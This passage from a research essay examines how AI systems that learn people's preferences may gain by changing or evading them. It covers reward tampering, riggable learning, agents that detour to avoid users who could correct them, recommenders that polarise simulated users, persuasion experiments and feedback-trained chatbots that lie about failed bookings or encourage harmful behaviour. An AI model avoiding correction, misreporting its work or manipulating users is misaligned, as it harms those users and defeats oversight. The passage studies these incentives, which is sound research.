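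*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) compares this repair with assistance games, in which the person's true reward function is hidden from the agent. Both are uninfluenceable, but an assistance game depends heavily on the designers' prior and on their model of how people's behaviour reflects what they want. Designers of a counterfactual agent can avoid specifying that model if the agent can learn how people give feedback, and if people would respond in the same way under the default policy. Neither approach prevents an agent from gathering information by harmful means, such as forceful interrogation.

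The repair also makes it harder for people to change their minds about how the AI should learn. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers have to decide a great deal in advance. This resembles Christiano's objection to relying on uncertainty, that someone must still specify the right learning procedure.

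### Uncertainty that gives people no hold

The agent that never asks its parents shows that an AI can stay uncertain about its goal without having any reason to defer. Its own rule gives each career a probability of one half until the end. Either parent could settle the question with a single word, and the agent already knows what that word would be. Judged only by its probabilities, it would look like the humble machine that Russell hopes for.

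In the off-switch game, the robot gains by hearing from the person because the plan is already good or bad and her answer helps the robot find out which. On the grid, hearing from a parent lowers the agent's expected reward from 4.9 to 0.7 because the answer changes what counts as success. On a larger grid, the agent would take a detour of about 40 moves to avoid a parent who might volunteer the answer. The theorem that free information can't hurt doesn't apply to information that changes the agent's goal.

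The first premise of the argument from changing preferences is that an AI defers while it is uncertain in ways that people can resolve. This premise therefore needs a further condition, that people's answers are evidence about something the AI can't alter. Without that condition, changing preferences don't help, because even if the parents changed their minds every year, the agent could keep avoiding the question.

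More ordinary designs can have the same problem. Arbital, a wiki that covered AI alignment, describes a delivery robot that is 60% confident its user wants a parcel at home and 40% confident they want it at the office. The robot always maximises the reward function it currently considers most likely, which rewards only home delivery. One route passes the restaurant where the user is having lunch. If the user sees the robot, there is a 40% chance they will redirect it to the office, which is worth nothing under its current reward function. So if home delivery is worth 1, the robot would give up as much as 0.4 to take another route. Passing the restaurant would get the parcel to the right place every time, compared with 60% of the time on the other route.

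Arbital suggests two remedies. The robot could learn that people object to being avoided, just as it learns their other preferences, or it could treat what the user wants as an ordinary unknown fact that future conversations will provide evidence about. Everitt and colleagues illustrate the second approach with an agent that starts out wrongly rewarded for collecting rocks instead of diamonds. The user will correct this if they meet. An agent that plans to protect its current reward function avoids the user, while one that is trying to learn the intended reward function and trusts the user goes straight to them.

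*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) provides some evidence on whether current language models avoid inconvenient information. Four models could choose to inspect safety evidence before launching a product. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failure after launch lost 150, and cancelling earned nothing. When inspection was free and created no duties, all four always inspected. When it created a duty to fix problems that might delay or cancel the launch, OpenAI's o3 inspected only 40% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 90%, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 still always did. When the duty remained without the threat of cancellation, o3's rate rose to 86% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's to 96%.

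None of the models said it skipped the evidence because it didn't want to know, though Tafveez warns that stated reasons can leave out what drove a decision. The results suggest that a threat to the payoff influences the models more than the duty to act on what they find. This resembles the agent on the grid, which has no aversion to learning and only protects its score. But the models chose whether to learn about a product's safety, in a single exchange with fixed payoffs, so the experiment doesn't show that they would avoid learning what people want.

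*Agents Need Not Know Their Purpose* (2024) proposes controlling an agent by lowering its score whenever it learns about a hidden part of its utility function. This "oblivious" agent can learn about that part only from outside feedback, and it can't erase its memory. If it misbehaves, people will explain what it did wrong, so it has a reason to act as they intend and avoid the explanation. But the penalty also gives it a reason to stop people from explaining, so they would have control over it only if it can't deceive or silence them.

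### When the person changes as well

Nobody's preferences change in the grid experiments. Each parent has one answer from the start, and the agent only affects which answer, if any, counts. A single reward function, settled by the end, then applies to everything the agent has done. In the DR-MDP, by contrast, the AI's actions can change the person's preferences, and the person may judge each step differently.

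The two models coincide if an AI judges everything it has done by what the person wants at the end, and can influence what the person ends up wanting. Carroll and colleagues call this the final reward objective, and it amounts to a riggable learning process. In the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories, influencing him then increases the AI's reward within one step instead of three. If the AI shows him a single video, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and scores that video at 100, whereas doing nothing would have scored 10.

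Whether learning is riggable for Ann's robot depends on how her taste changes and on what the robot treats as settling the question. The table is for a robot that can predict her answers.

| What settles which drink Ann wants | Her taste is fixed | Her taste drifts by itself | The robot can change her taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she wanted this morning | Uninfluenceable | Uninfluenceable | Uninfluenceable |
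| What she wants tonight | Uninfluenceable | Uninfluenceable | Riggable |
| What she would have wanted tonight without the robot | Uninfluenceable | Uninfluenceable | Uninfluenceable |
| Her first answer, whenever the robot asks | Riggable | Riggable | Riggable |

Preference drift alone doesn't make learning riggable, since what Ann will want tonight can be a fact outside the robot's control even if nobody knows it yet. But if her first answer is final, drift gives the robot more ways to rig the learning. Suppose coffee is easier for the robot to make. If Ann always wanted tea, the robot could avoid asking her but could never get her to say "coffee". If she is equally likely to want either on any given day, and the robot can tell which from her mood, it can wait for a day when she will say "coffee" and ask her only then. It has a 99% chance of finding such a day within a week.

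Uninfluenceable learning prevents an agent from changing the goal it learns, but it does not protect the person the agent learns from. A reader's comment on *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post that introduces the paper by Armstrong and colleagues, gives the example of an agent whose reward is how much its teacher smiles. The learning process is uninfluenceable because nothing the agent does can change that goal, but the agent has a strong incentive to give the teacher drugs that cause smiling.

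Assistance games have a similar gap. *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* discusses an exchange in which the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah points out that an agent playing an assistance game optimally won't rig its learning, relative to the prior its designers gave it. The post replies that the agent may instead infer a reward function that makes the same behaviour optimal. For example, people refuse heroin if asked first, but may want it after being forced to take it. An AI that assumes people always know and act on a single reward function could conclude that they value heroin as long as nobody asks them beforehand, which would give it a reason not to ask.

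Forbidding the AI to change anyone's tastes would prevent this, but would also rule out harmless changes. The post's example is someone who feels sick at the thought of strawberries but would come to love them after a few tries. Most people would let an AI gently argue for the strawberries but never force heroin on anyone. The AI can't learn this distinction from behaviour unless its designers have already told it how behaviour relates to preferences. Shah agrees that assistance games don't come close to addressing the challenge of people learning new preferences.

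## Evidence that systems shift or narrow preferences

Mathematical models can show that an AI would gain from changing people, but not whether any real system does so. There is good evidence that recommenders and chatbots can change what people think and do, but evidence that a system changes people because it gains from the change is much harder to find.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) suggests a way to test whether a recommender is exploiting its influence on users' preferences. The test compares the policy the recommender learned with the policy the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. If the two policies would ever recommend different things, the recommender is exploiting its influence. Researchers can switch off this effect in a simulation but not in real people, so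 most of the evidence about incentives comes from simulations, and most studies of real people can't show why the system acted as it did.

### Simulated recommenders

In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a recommender offers a user 30 political articles, one at a time, and earns a reward for each click. Each article is left-wing, centrist or right-wing. The "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on any other. The recommender has to infer these probabilities from the user's clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans also assumed that articles from the opposing side gradually make partisan users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. They based this assumption on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

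The recommender was trained with Q-learning on five types of user. With left-wing users, it spent most of the first quarter of the session identifying their politics, showed them mainly right-wing articles in the second quarter, and then switched to left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It could not polarise the centrist, so it mostly showed them what they already liked.

The second stage initially loses about 2.3 clicks on average, because it shows the "strong left" user seven or eight right-wing articles instead of left-wing ones. The recommender recovers these clicks over the last 15 articles if the user's chance of clicking on left-wing articles has risen from 40% to about 55%.

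Polarising users gained the recommender few extra clicks, even in a simulation that made this strategy possible. A crude rule that recommended the first ten articles at random, and then always chose the source with the best click rate so far, earned about as many clicks. But when Kasirzadeh and Evans repeated the training, the recommender kept learning to polarise users, and it also polarised types of user that were not in its training.

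Kasirzadeh and Evans measured clicks rather than predictability. Someone who clicks on 55% of left-wing articles is slightly harder to predict than someone who clicks on 40%, and becomes the easier of the two to predict only when their rate rises above 60%.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), which predates the DR-MDP, uses a simulation designed to give the recommender an incentive to make users predictable. The simulation represents each user's preferences and each item of content as directions on a circle, and engagement is highest when the two match. Users start near 130°. Users whose preferences are near 270° choose much more consistently than those near 80°. If two items are equally common in the feed, a user near 270° is about 55 times as likely to choose one that matches their preferences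 exactly as one at right angles to them. For a user near 80°, the ratio is less than 3.

These users also tend to adopt preferences they expect their feed to satisfy. With a random feed, they mostly drifted towards 80°. A recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement pulled them the other way, towards 270°, 140° from where they began. A recommender that optimised for only the next choice had a similar but weaker effect. The table gives the total engagement for each, judged by three sets of preferences.

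| Recommender | Users' preferences at the time | Their initial preferences | Preferences they would have had with a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considers only the next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |

The long-term recommender earned more engagement, but its content had no value under the users' original preferences. This resembles what happened to Bob under the real-time reward objective. The users who moved to 270° also became more predictable, because the simulation was designed that way.

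Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a set-up in which the incentive to change people would lead a system trained with reinforcement learning to do so. Their simulation shows that a system can learn through standard training to make people more predictable if this increases engagement. It can't show whether real people have any preferences that would make them as predictable as the simulated users near 270°.

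### How the assumed psychology drives the results

The results of simulations like these depend heavily on how the simulated users change. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) shows this by modelling three effects from psychology. The table describes what happens if a recommender always offers each user the item with the highest predicted rating.

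| Effect | How people change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mere exposure | They come to like whatever they see often | Their preferences settle on one item, which the recommender keeps repeating |
| Operant conditioning | They move towards content that is better than they expected and away from content that is worse | Their interest grows, collapses into boredom and then starts again |
| Hedonic adaptation | They return to their usual preferences after a while | Their preferences end up the same whatever they see |

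In the mere-exposure model, each recommendation moves the user's preferences a tenth of the remaining distance towards the recommended item, so recommending the same item twenty times moves them 88% of the way. The same recommender could narrow people's tastes, bore them or have no lasting effect, depending on which model of preference change is right.

Real people probably show more than one of these effects. In an advertising experiment that Curmei and colleagues review, each additional exposure to a product shape raised people's rating of that shape by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. In another experiment, people's enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute in. Curmei and colleagues criticise the simulation by Carroll and colleagues for not discussing whether its theory of how people choose their preferences applies to recommenders. They also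 criticise a model in which repeated recommendations make someone's interest in an item grow without limit, which is implausible.

They also show that a system can shift people's preferences even while giving them a varied feed. One of their simulated recommenders offers only items in the direction the user's tastes have just moved. If users follow the mere-exposure model, this recommender achieves higher engagement and more variety than a standard one, because it keeps their preferences moving.

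A system can also narrow people's preferences without having any incentive to do so. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) analyses a recommender designed as if its users' preferences were fixed, although each recommendation draws those preferences towards it. Under certain conditions, the recommender still learns what its users prefer, but it can polarise them if it rarely tries anything beyond what has already worked. It never chooses an item for its effect on preferences, because its design assumes there is no such effect. So an increase in polarisation among a recommender's users doesn't show that the recommender gained from polarising them.

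### Field data on recommenders

Russell argues that recommenders already make people more predictable and more extreme. Kasirzadeh and Evans report that large platforms such as Facebook have begun to use reinforcement learning, so the incentive to change users in this way is not purely hypothetical. But it probably doesn't explain much of what recommenders do. Changing what someone wants probably takes long exposure, and any single recommendation contributes very little to that, whereas the system gains immediately by showing people things they already like.

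Suppose an extreme video has a 40% chance of a click and an ordinary one has a 30% chance, and that watching the extreme one raises the chance of a click by 0.01 percentage points on each of the next 100 visits. Showing the extreme video then gains 0.1 expected clicks immediately and 0.01 over the later visits. The recommender would promote extreme videos whether or not they changed viewers' preferences, and the later gain would be very hard to detect among noisy clicks.

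The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) describes two large field experiments that changed the feeds of Facebook and Instagram users and found no effect on how polarised their opinions were. Nyhan and colleagues showed people less content from sources that shared their politics, and Guess and colleagues showed them fewer reshared posts.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X to either its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one engaged more. They also became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to consider the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.

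Turning the algorithm off did not have a comparable opposite effect. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm promoted conservative content and led people to follow conservative activists, whom they continued to follow after it was off. This may help explain why the earlier experiments found so little. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* points out that those experiments couldn't show whether the algorithm had already shaped people's views before they began.

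The X experiment measured opinions and behaviour. It found no detectable effect on party identification, which is probably closer to a deep preference than an opinion about a current issue is. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that political identities may take much longer to change than the several weeks the experiment lasted.

Changing how a platform ranks posts can also reduce polarisation. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative rankings on real users, four of them designed to reduce polarisation. Three of its ten main outcomes changed significantly: polarisation, how often people had positive experiences and how long they actively used the platform.

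These experiments give good evidence that ranking affects opinions, but they do not show that a platform's algorithm promotes content because of those effects. The recommender in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation pushed left-wing users further left and right-wing users further right, whereas X's algorithm moved people in one direction on average. That could happen simply because the posts it promoted were popular.

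A shift in opinion can also make people either more or less predictable. Suppose a forecaster knows only what share of people hold some opinion. If that share rises by 4.7 points from 50%, the forecaster's average squared error falls from 0.250 to 0.248. If it rises by the same amount from 30%, the error increases from 0.210 to 0.227. A better test of Russell's claim would be to train a predictor on equal amounts of data from both groups in an experiment like the one on X. If he is right, the predictor should make fewer errors about the people with the algorithmic feed.

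Experiments on individuals may also miss effects on society. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that we can't infer changes in a collective outcome such as polarisation from experiments that change what a sample of individuals see. People also influence each other, so someone with a chronological feed may pick up opinions from friends who use the algorithm.

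The evidence about whether recommenders narrow what people see is mixed. Lankireddy and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Nguyen and colleagues, in which users of a film recommender received a narrower set of recommendations over time. Curmei and colleagues cite an audit which found that recommended content was more diverse than what people consumed on their own. Neither finding is directly about preferences. A narrower set of films could mean that the recommender has changed someone's taste or that it has learned what they like.

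### Chatbots with instructions to persuade

Unlike a feed, a chatbot can argue with people. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how much this matters in ordinary use. They built a chatbot and paid registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 participants into three groups.

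For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), but only when the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end, one of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, these effects would correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points. The 1-point shift could easily be due to chance, although the effect across all three questions was barely statistically significant.

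The covert chatbot had few openings to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in its group never encountered the subject. But this explains only part of the difference, because Velez and colleagues estimate that even among people who received the argument, the effect was only about 0.07 standard deviations. People whose earlier conversations suggested more openings heard the argument more often but did not change their minds more.

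Timing may explain some of the remaining difference, because Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, contacted people again five to ten months after an AI had tried to persuade them. The effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. If the effect of the open conversation about basic income faded by the same proportion, it would fall from 0.36 to about 0.05, not much more than the effect of eight weeks of covert argument. That would probably take months, though. In a separate test by Velez and colleagues, a conversation about social media still had 60% of its effect after three weeks.

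Hackenburg and colleagues mainly tested whether AI persuades people better than skilled humans do, using four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. The human persuaders included professional fundraisers and 56 elite debaters. The debaters chose the issues and had paid time to prepare, but the AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further. Coaching from the same AI did not significantly improve the debaters' results. In the last experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while the fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

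The AI's advantage over the debaters disappeared when it had to write as briefly and slowly as they did. Across the experiments, persuaders who made more checkable claims changed people's minds more, and inaccurate claims seemed to work about as well as accurate ones. This suggests that the AI, like the doctor who warned Ann about coffee, mostly changed what people believed and not what they ultimately wanted. Hackenburg and colleagues could no longer detect the effect on giving when people faced a new decision about donating about four and a half months later.

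Both studies measured opinions, and Hackenburg and colleagues also measured behaviour through donations, but neither measure shows whether people became more predictable. The researchers told the AI to persuade people, so the results show what an AI can do but not what it would have an incentive to do.

The basic income experiment suggests that an AI trained to please its users would have some reason not to argue with them. People who used the covert chatbot were more likely to think it was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it or recommend it. Velez and colleagues also used a model that predicts which replies users will like, and it rated the covert chatbot's replies well above openly persuasive replies to the same messages.

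### Models trained on users' feedback

An AI trained to please people may still have an incentive to influence them in other ways. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this by training language models to get a thumbs-up from simulated users. Most of the experiments used a small version of Llama 3 that had already had safety training and was never told to manipulate anyone.

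In one setting, users ask a chatbot therapist about problems such as the temptation to use drugs. Some give a thumbs-up if the chatbot encourages harmful behaviour. Even when only 2% of users responded this way, the model learned to recognise them from what they revealed about themselves. It encouraged their harmful behaviour and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language detected no difference between this model and the original.

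This is closer to learning preferences than to steering them, because the model found people who would already reward harmful advice and didn't need to change anyone. Each conversation also had only one reply, so changing someone couldn't earn the model more reward later.

Another setting comes closer to steering. Users are unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who do have a good experience and may rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. Williams and colleagues admit that it is unrealistic for everyone to enjoy the harmful choice, but they argue that a model could learn to encourage only the people who would, as it did in the therapy setting.

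In a third setting, the chatbot tries to book a ticket and gets an error that the user can't see. It learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Williams and colleagues then used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying but began to talk people out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filtering removed the incentive to deceive people about the booking but left an incentive to change whether they wanted it.

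Williams and colleagues measured the simulated users' ratings and actions, but not how predictable the users became. Harmful behaviour did not increase significantly when they trained models on conversations of up to ten steps rather than one or two, although Theorem 1 might lead us to expect an effect from longer horizons. They attribute this result to unstable training, so it is only weak evidence that longer horizons are safe.

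The results depend on how realistic the simulated users are, but there is some related evidence from real people. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues, which found that training on human feedback can make models mislead the people who rate their answers to factual and coding questions. Those models received higher ratings by changing what people believed about an answer. To test whether models also learn to change what people want, researchers would have to retrain them repeatedly on feedback from the same real users. Williams and colleagues decided against experiments with real users because they would be very expensive and possibly unethical.

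## Objectives meant to remove the incentive

Bob's AI turned him into a conspiracy theorist because its objective added up his reactions as he changed. With another objective, it might not have changed him. Designers could therefore try to make the fifth premise true, that the AI does not control how preferences change, through their choice of objective.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and ask whether each would lead an AI to influence people in ways they might not want. The argument from changing preferences also depends on the AI remaining uncertain about something people can tell it today. An objective could remove the AI's reason to change Ann without giving it a reason to ask her anything.

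### Eight ways to score the same events

In the table, *r*ₜ(θ) is the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives to step *t*, θₜ is the person's actual state at that step, and H is the number of steps. Nₜ(θ) is the probability that the person would have been in state θ at step *t* if the AI had done nothing. Σ is the sum over all steps, and the AI maximises the expected value of this sum.

| Objective | What the AI maximises | Motive | Main failure |
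|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ *r*ₜ(θₜ) | The person living through a moment is the best judge of it | The AI gains by giving people preferences that score higher |
| Final reward | Σ *r*ₜ(θ_H) | People judge better in hindsight | The AI can shape the person who does the judging |
| Initial reward | Σ *r*ₜ(θ₀) | An AI that ignores later preferences should have no reason to change them | It locks in old preferences and may change people anyway |
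| Natural-shift reward | Σ (sum over θ of Nₜ(θ) × *r*ₜ(θ)) | People should be free to change as they would have without the AI | It may serve a person who no longer exists |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σ *r*ₜ(θₜ), using only policies that leave the natural reward evolution unchanged | This rules out influence directly | Often the AI may only do nothing |
| Myopic reward | *r*ₜ(θₜ) for the current step alone | An AI that ignores the future can't plan to exploit it | It still produces clickbait, and the AI is less capable |
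| Privileged reward | Σ *r*ₜ(θ*) for one chosen state θ* | Some states of mind are better guides than others | Someone has to choose θ* |
| ParetoUD | No single total: every θ must rate the policy at least as good as inaction, and no other such policy may be better for one θ and worse for none | No version of the person should lose | Often the AI may only do nothing |

Companies already use training methods that resemble some of these objectives. When people compare a language model's responses, their ratings reflect their state of mind after the responses have affected them. This resembles the final reward objective, and the model can gain by flattering readers or hiding information from them. Learning someone's preferences once and optimising for them from then on resembles the initial reward objective.

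### The poet who gets what he asked for

Initial reward, which seems like the obvious remedy for Bob, has the AI judge everything by the preferences he started with. An AI with this objective can still gain by changing a person's preferences, as Carroll and colleagues show with an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit.

Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if the life would not make him happy. He does nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him. Once he is a poet, he dislikes the life and scores each day of it at −10. Suppose that he would score each of those days at 10 if he still had his ambition, and that he scores every other day at 0 in either state of mind. Encouragement makes him a poet the next day, and if it stops, he gives up poetry and his ambition returns. The table gives the totals over ten days, starting with a day on which he is not yet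 a poet.

| What the AI does | Judged by ambitious Derek | Judged by Derek as he is each day |
|---|---|---|
| Never encourages him | 0 | 0 |
| Encourages him every day | 90 | −90 |
| Encourages him only on days when he wants to be a poet | 50 | −50 |

An AI with the initial reward objective encourages Derek every day. It changes his preferences even though it gains nothing from the change itself, because the life he asked for changes them. The natural-shift objective has the same result, since Derek would have kept his ambition without the AI.

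With the final reward objective, the AI keeps Derek writing poetry for nine days, then stops encouraging him on the last day so that his ambition returns in time for him to look back and score the whole period at 90.

In the last row of the table, the AI makes a new plan every day from Derek's preferences that day, and Derek keeps taking up poetry and dropping it. Carroll and colleagues note that this way of planning is essentially the same as a method that Everitt and colleagues proposed for avoiding incentives to influence people.

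It isn't obvious that the AI wrongs Derek by encouraging him, since he wanted the life and accepted that it might make him unhappy. Carroll and colleagues consider the result undesirable but acknowledge that readers may disagree. Either way, the example shows that an AI can still influence people's preferences when its objective ignores later changes to them.

### Old preferences and imaginary people

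The initial reward objective can also make an AI keep people's preferences from changing. Carroll and colleagues describe a video game in which a person and a robot make onion soup. The person can put onions in the pots or deliver finished soups, and comes to enjoy whichever task they do. At first they care only about deliveries. If the robot maximises that initial preference, it may block them from picking up onions, even when their help with onions would raise the team's score. This is because a person who starts to enjoy handling onions will make fewer deliveries.

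With the real-time objective, the same robot has the opposite incentive. Each soup takes three onions, so a person who enjoys handling onions has more to enjoy than one who enjoys delivering soup. The robot therefore blocks deliveries until the person gives up and turns to onions.

Periodically asking people for their preferences doesn't reliably prevent lock-in. If Bob had been a conspiracy theorist when the AI first learned his preferences, it would have kept showing him conspiracy theories, and at the next survey he would have asked for more.

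The natural-shift objective avoids some of this, because the target can move as the person would have moved. But it works poorly once the AI's actions have changed the real person. In the earlier clickbait example, the user would have kept trusting the site if it had shown only news, so the AI judges each day by the preferences of a trusting user. Ten days of clickbait score 100 by those preferences, and ten days of news score 80. The AI therefore keeps showing clickbait after it has driven the actual user away, and that user gets only 28 from the ten days.

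Privileged reward does not tie the target to a particular date. One candidate for θ* is Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. This may be the right ideal, but nobody has ever been in that state of mind, so nobody can report what it is like to judge from it. Even an AI that served it perfectly might change people the way Derek's does.

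### When every version of a person has a veto

Carroll and colleagues themselves proposed the constrained objective and ParetoUD. The constraint works as intended, but in all five examples in their main comparison, the best policy it allows is to do nothing (or, for the news site, to show ordinary news). It protects Bob, but it also stops the personal trainer from ever nudging Diana to exercise.

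ParetoUD allows influence if every version of the person would welcome it. Taylor, for example, can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and the AI could persuade Taylor to do either. Taylor would come to prefer whichever career the AI encouraged, but every version of Taylor, including the undecided one, agrees that staying stuck is worst, so the AI may encourage either career.

Such agreement is probably rare. Every state of mind that the AI could bring about gets a veto, even if the AI would never bring it about. If Ann's robot could turn her into someone who thinks drinking tea is wicked, the preferences she would then have could prevent it from making her tea now. The more ways an AI can influence people, the more vetoes it has to respect, so a very persuasive AI might be unable to do anything. Kanwal and Tran likewise object that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in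 real situations. Carroll and colleagues anticipate this objection, replying that if no policy is unambiguously good, designers should perhaps reconsider whether to build the system.

ParetoUD can also permit too much. In another example, Charlie always drinks one unit of water a day less than he aims for. He wants to drink two units but drinks one, and he scores this at −1. The AI can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three. He then drinks the two units he originally wanted, but he scores his situation at −5 because he is worried and still short of his new target.

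Frightening Charlie passes the ParetoUD test, because every version of him would rather he had the extra water. The test compares policies by one set of preferences at a time. It doesn't measure whether he is more content than before, since that would require putting scores from different versions of Charlie on the same scale. Avoiding such comparisons is reasonable, given how easily they can be exploited under the real-time objective, but it means an "unambiguously desirable" policy can leave someone feeling much worse.

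### What Ann can still tell the robot

The eight objectives also give an AI different things to be uncertain about. The next table shows whether Ann, as she is today, could resolve that uncertainty for her robot.

| Objective | What the robot needs to know | Whether Ann can tell it today |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | What she wants now and how it could change her | She can tell it what she wants now |
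| Final reward | What she will want at the end | Not yet, and the robot can influence the answer |
| Initial reward | What she wanted at the start | Less and less as she changes |
| Natural-shift reward | What she would want if the robot had done nothing | Yes, until the robot influences her |
| Constrained real-time reward | What she wants now | Yes, if asking her doesn't change her |
| Myopic reward | What she wants at this step | Yes, but only an answer that helps immediately is worth having |
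| Privileged reward | What the chosen version of her would want | Only as far as she resembles that version |
| ParetoUD | What every version of her would want | She can speak only for herself as she is |

Under the initial reward objective, the robot can finish learning about its target but may remain uncertain about it. Suppose the robot has tracked Ann's taste for years, with the same step variance of 0.01 and error variance of 1 as before, and its target is what she wanted on one particular day. After that day's rating, its estimate of the target has a variance of 0.095. Her later ratings still help a little because her taste hasn't changed much, but no number of them can reduce the variance below about 0.05.

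On the day itself, the robot moves its estimate of the target by 9.5% of any surprise in Ann's rating. It moves the estimate by only about 0.5% of a surprise 30 days later, and by less than a thousandth of 1% of one 100 days later. So the robot is still uncertain about its goal but soon has almost no reason to ask Ann about it. If she now hates the drink she used to love, the robot learns very little about its goal from her complaint.

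With the natural-shift objective, Ann's answers are good evidence as long as the robot leaves her preferences alone. Suppose the robot then influences her so much that her taste takes none of the random steps it would otherwise have taken. Her answers lose their value as evidence as quickly as with the initial reward objective, but the variance of the robot's uncertainty now grows by 0.01 a day. After 1,000 days the variance is about 10, nearly a hundred times the level it settled at when the robot was tracking Ann's actual taste.

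Drift makes this robot's uncertainty last and grow, but deferring to Ann would do almost nothing to reduce it. The robot might learn more from people like Ann who have never owned a robot. The objective's one advantage is that influencing Ann would make the robot's target harder to learn, which gives the robot some reason not to start.

The constrained objective fits the argument best. The robot's target is what Ann wants now, it stays uncertain because her preferences drift, she can answer its questions, and it is not allowed to change her preferences. But the constraint requires the probabilities of her later preferences to be exactly what they would have been if the robot had done nothing. If asking about tea makes her even slightly more likely to develop a taste for it, the robot is not allowed to ask. Given the evidence that people often construct preferences when asked about them, a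 strict constraint could forbid the questions that deference depends on.

A robot that makes a new plan each day from Ann's current preferences, like the AI that makes Derek alternate, also has a recurring reason to ask what she wants. But each day it judges the whole future by her preferences that day. If it thought Ann would currently be glad to be rid of the off switch, it would have no reason to keep the switch in case she wanted it next year.

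### Ignoring the gains that come through influence

Another approach leaves the AI free to act but stops it from counting any benefit that comes from changing people. Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt proposed this in 2022 under the name path-specific objectives.

A recommended video can lead to clicks because it matches what the user already likes, or because it changes what they like and so leads to more clicks later. A path-specific objective counts only the first effect. Designers score the AI's choices as if the user's preferences had developed naturally, so the method is closely related to natural-shift reward.

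Suppose one video has a 30% chance of a click and no later effects. A second has a 25% chance, but it makes the user one percentage point more likely to click on each of the next 20 visits. An AI that maximises total clicks shows the second video, because it adds 0.25 + 20 × 0.01 = 0.45 expected clicks. The path-specific objective counts only the 0.25, so an AI with that objective shows the first video.

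The objective removes the AI's reason to influence people, but the AI may still influence them by accident. If the second video had a 40% chance of an immediate click, the AI would show it regardless of its effect on the user's preferences. Farquhar and colleagues assume that accidental effects are usually milder than incentivized ones, and they call a setting "stable" if this holds. Carroll and colleagues point out that many real settings don't seem stable, and they give Farquhar and colleagues' own simulated recommender as an example. Recommenders probably gain little from gradually changing users' preferences, so removing this incentive may not change much.

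### Rewarding an AI for keeping people the same

Designers could instead reward an AI for leaving people's preferences unchanged, the second objective that Dean and Morgenstern study. Their model represents a user's taste as a direction. At each step, the site's reward is *p*ₜ · *p*₀, which is 1 if the taste still points in its original direction and falls as it turns away.

Suppose a user's taste points at 0°, and the site has one video at 30° and another at −30°. Recommending either one repeatedly would draw the taste towards it, until the reward settled at cos 30°, or about 0.87. Dean and Morgenstern prove that even a site that always recommends the video closest to the user's original taste keeps losing reward indefinitely, unless that video matches the taste exactly. If the site instead chooses between the two videos at random with equal probability, the pulls cancel out and the taste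 settles at 0°, provided the user becomes less sensitive to each new recommendation over time. The user then rates the videos at about 0.87, instead of the 1 they would eventually give if the site let their taste move all the way to one of them.

Uncomfortably, a site can use the same method to move people's tastes instead of holding them still. If it shows the first video 80% of the time, for example, the user's taste settles at about 23°. With a varied enough catalogue, it can move tastes almost anywhere it chooses.

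In this model, only recommendations change people. Real people also change for many other reasons, and the reward falls whatever the cause. If a friend gets Ann interested in running, the site would get more reward by showing her videos that make her lose that interest. If she tells the site that her interests have changed, her report shows how far she has moved from its target, which gives the site a reason to move her back. The AI would then treat drift as a problem to correct, whereas the argument from changing preferences depends on drift giving the AI a reason to listen to her.

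### Which changes are legitimate

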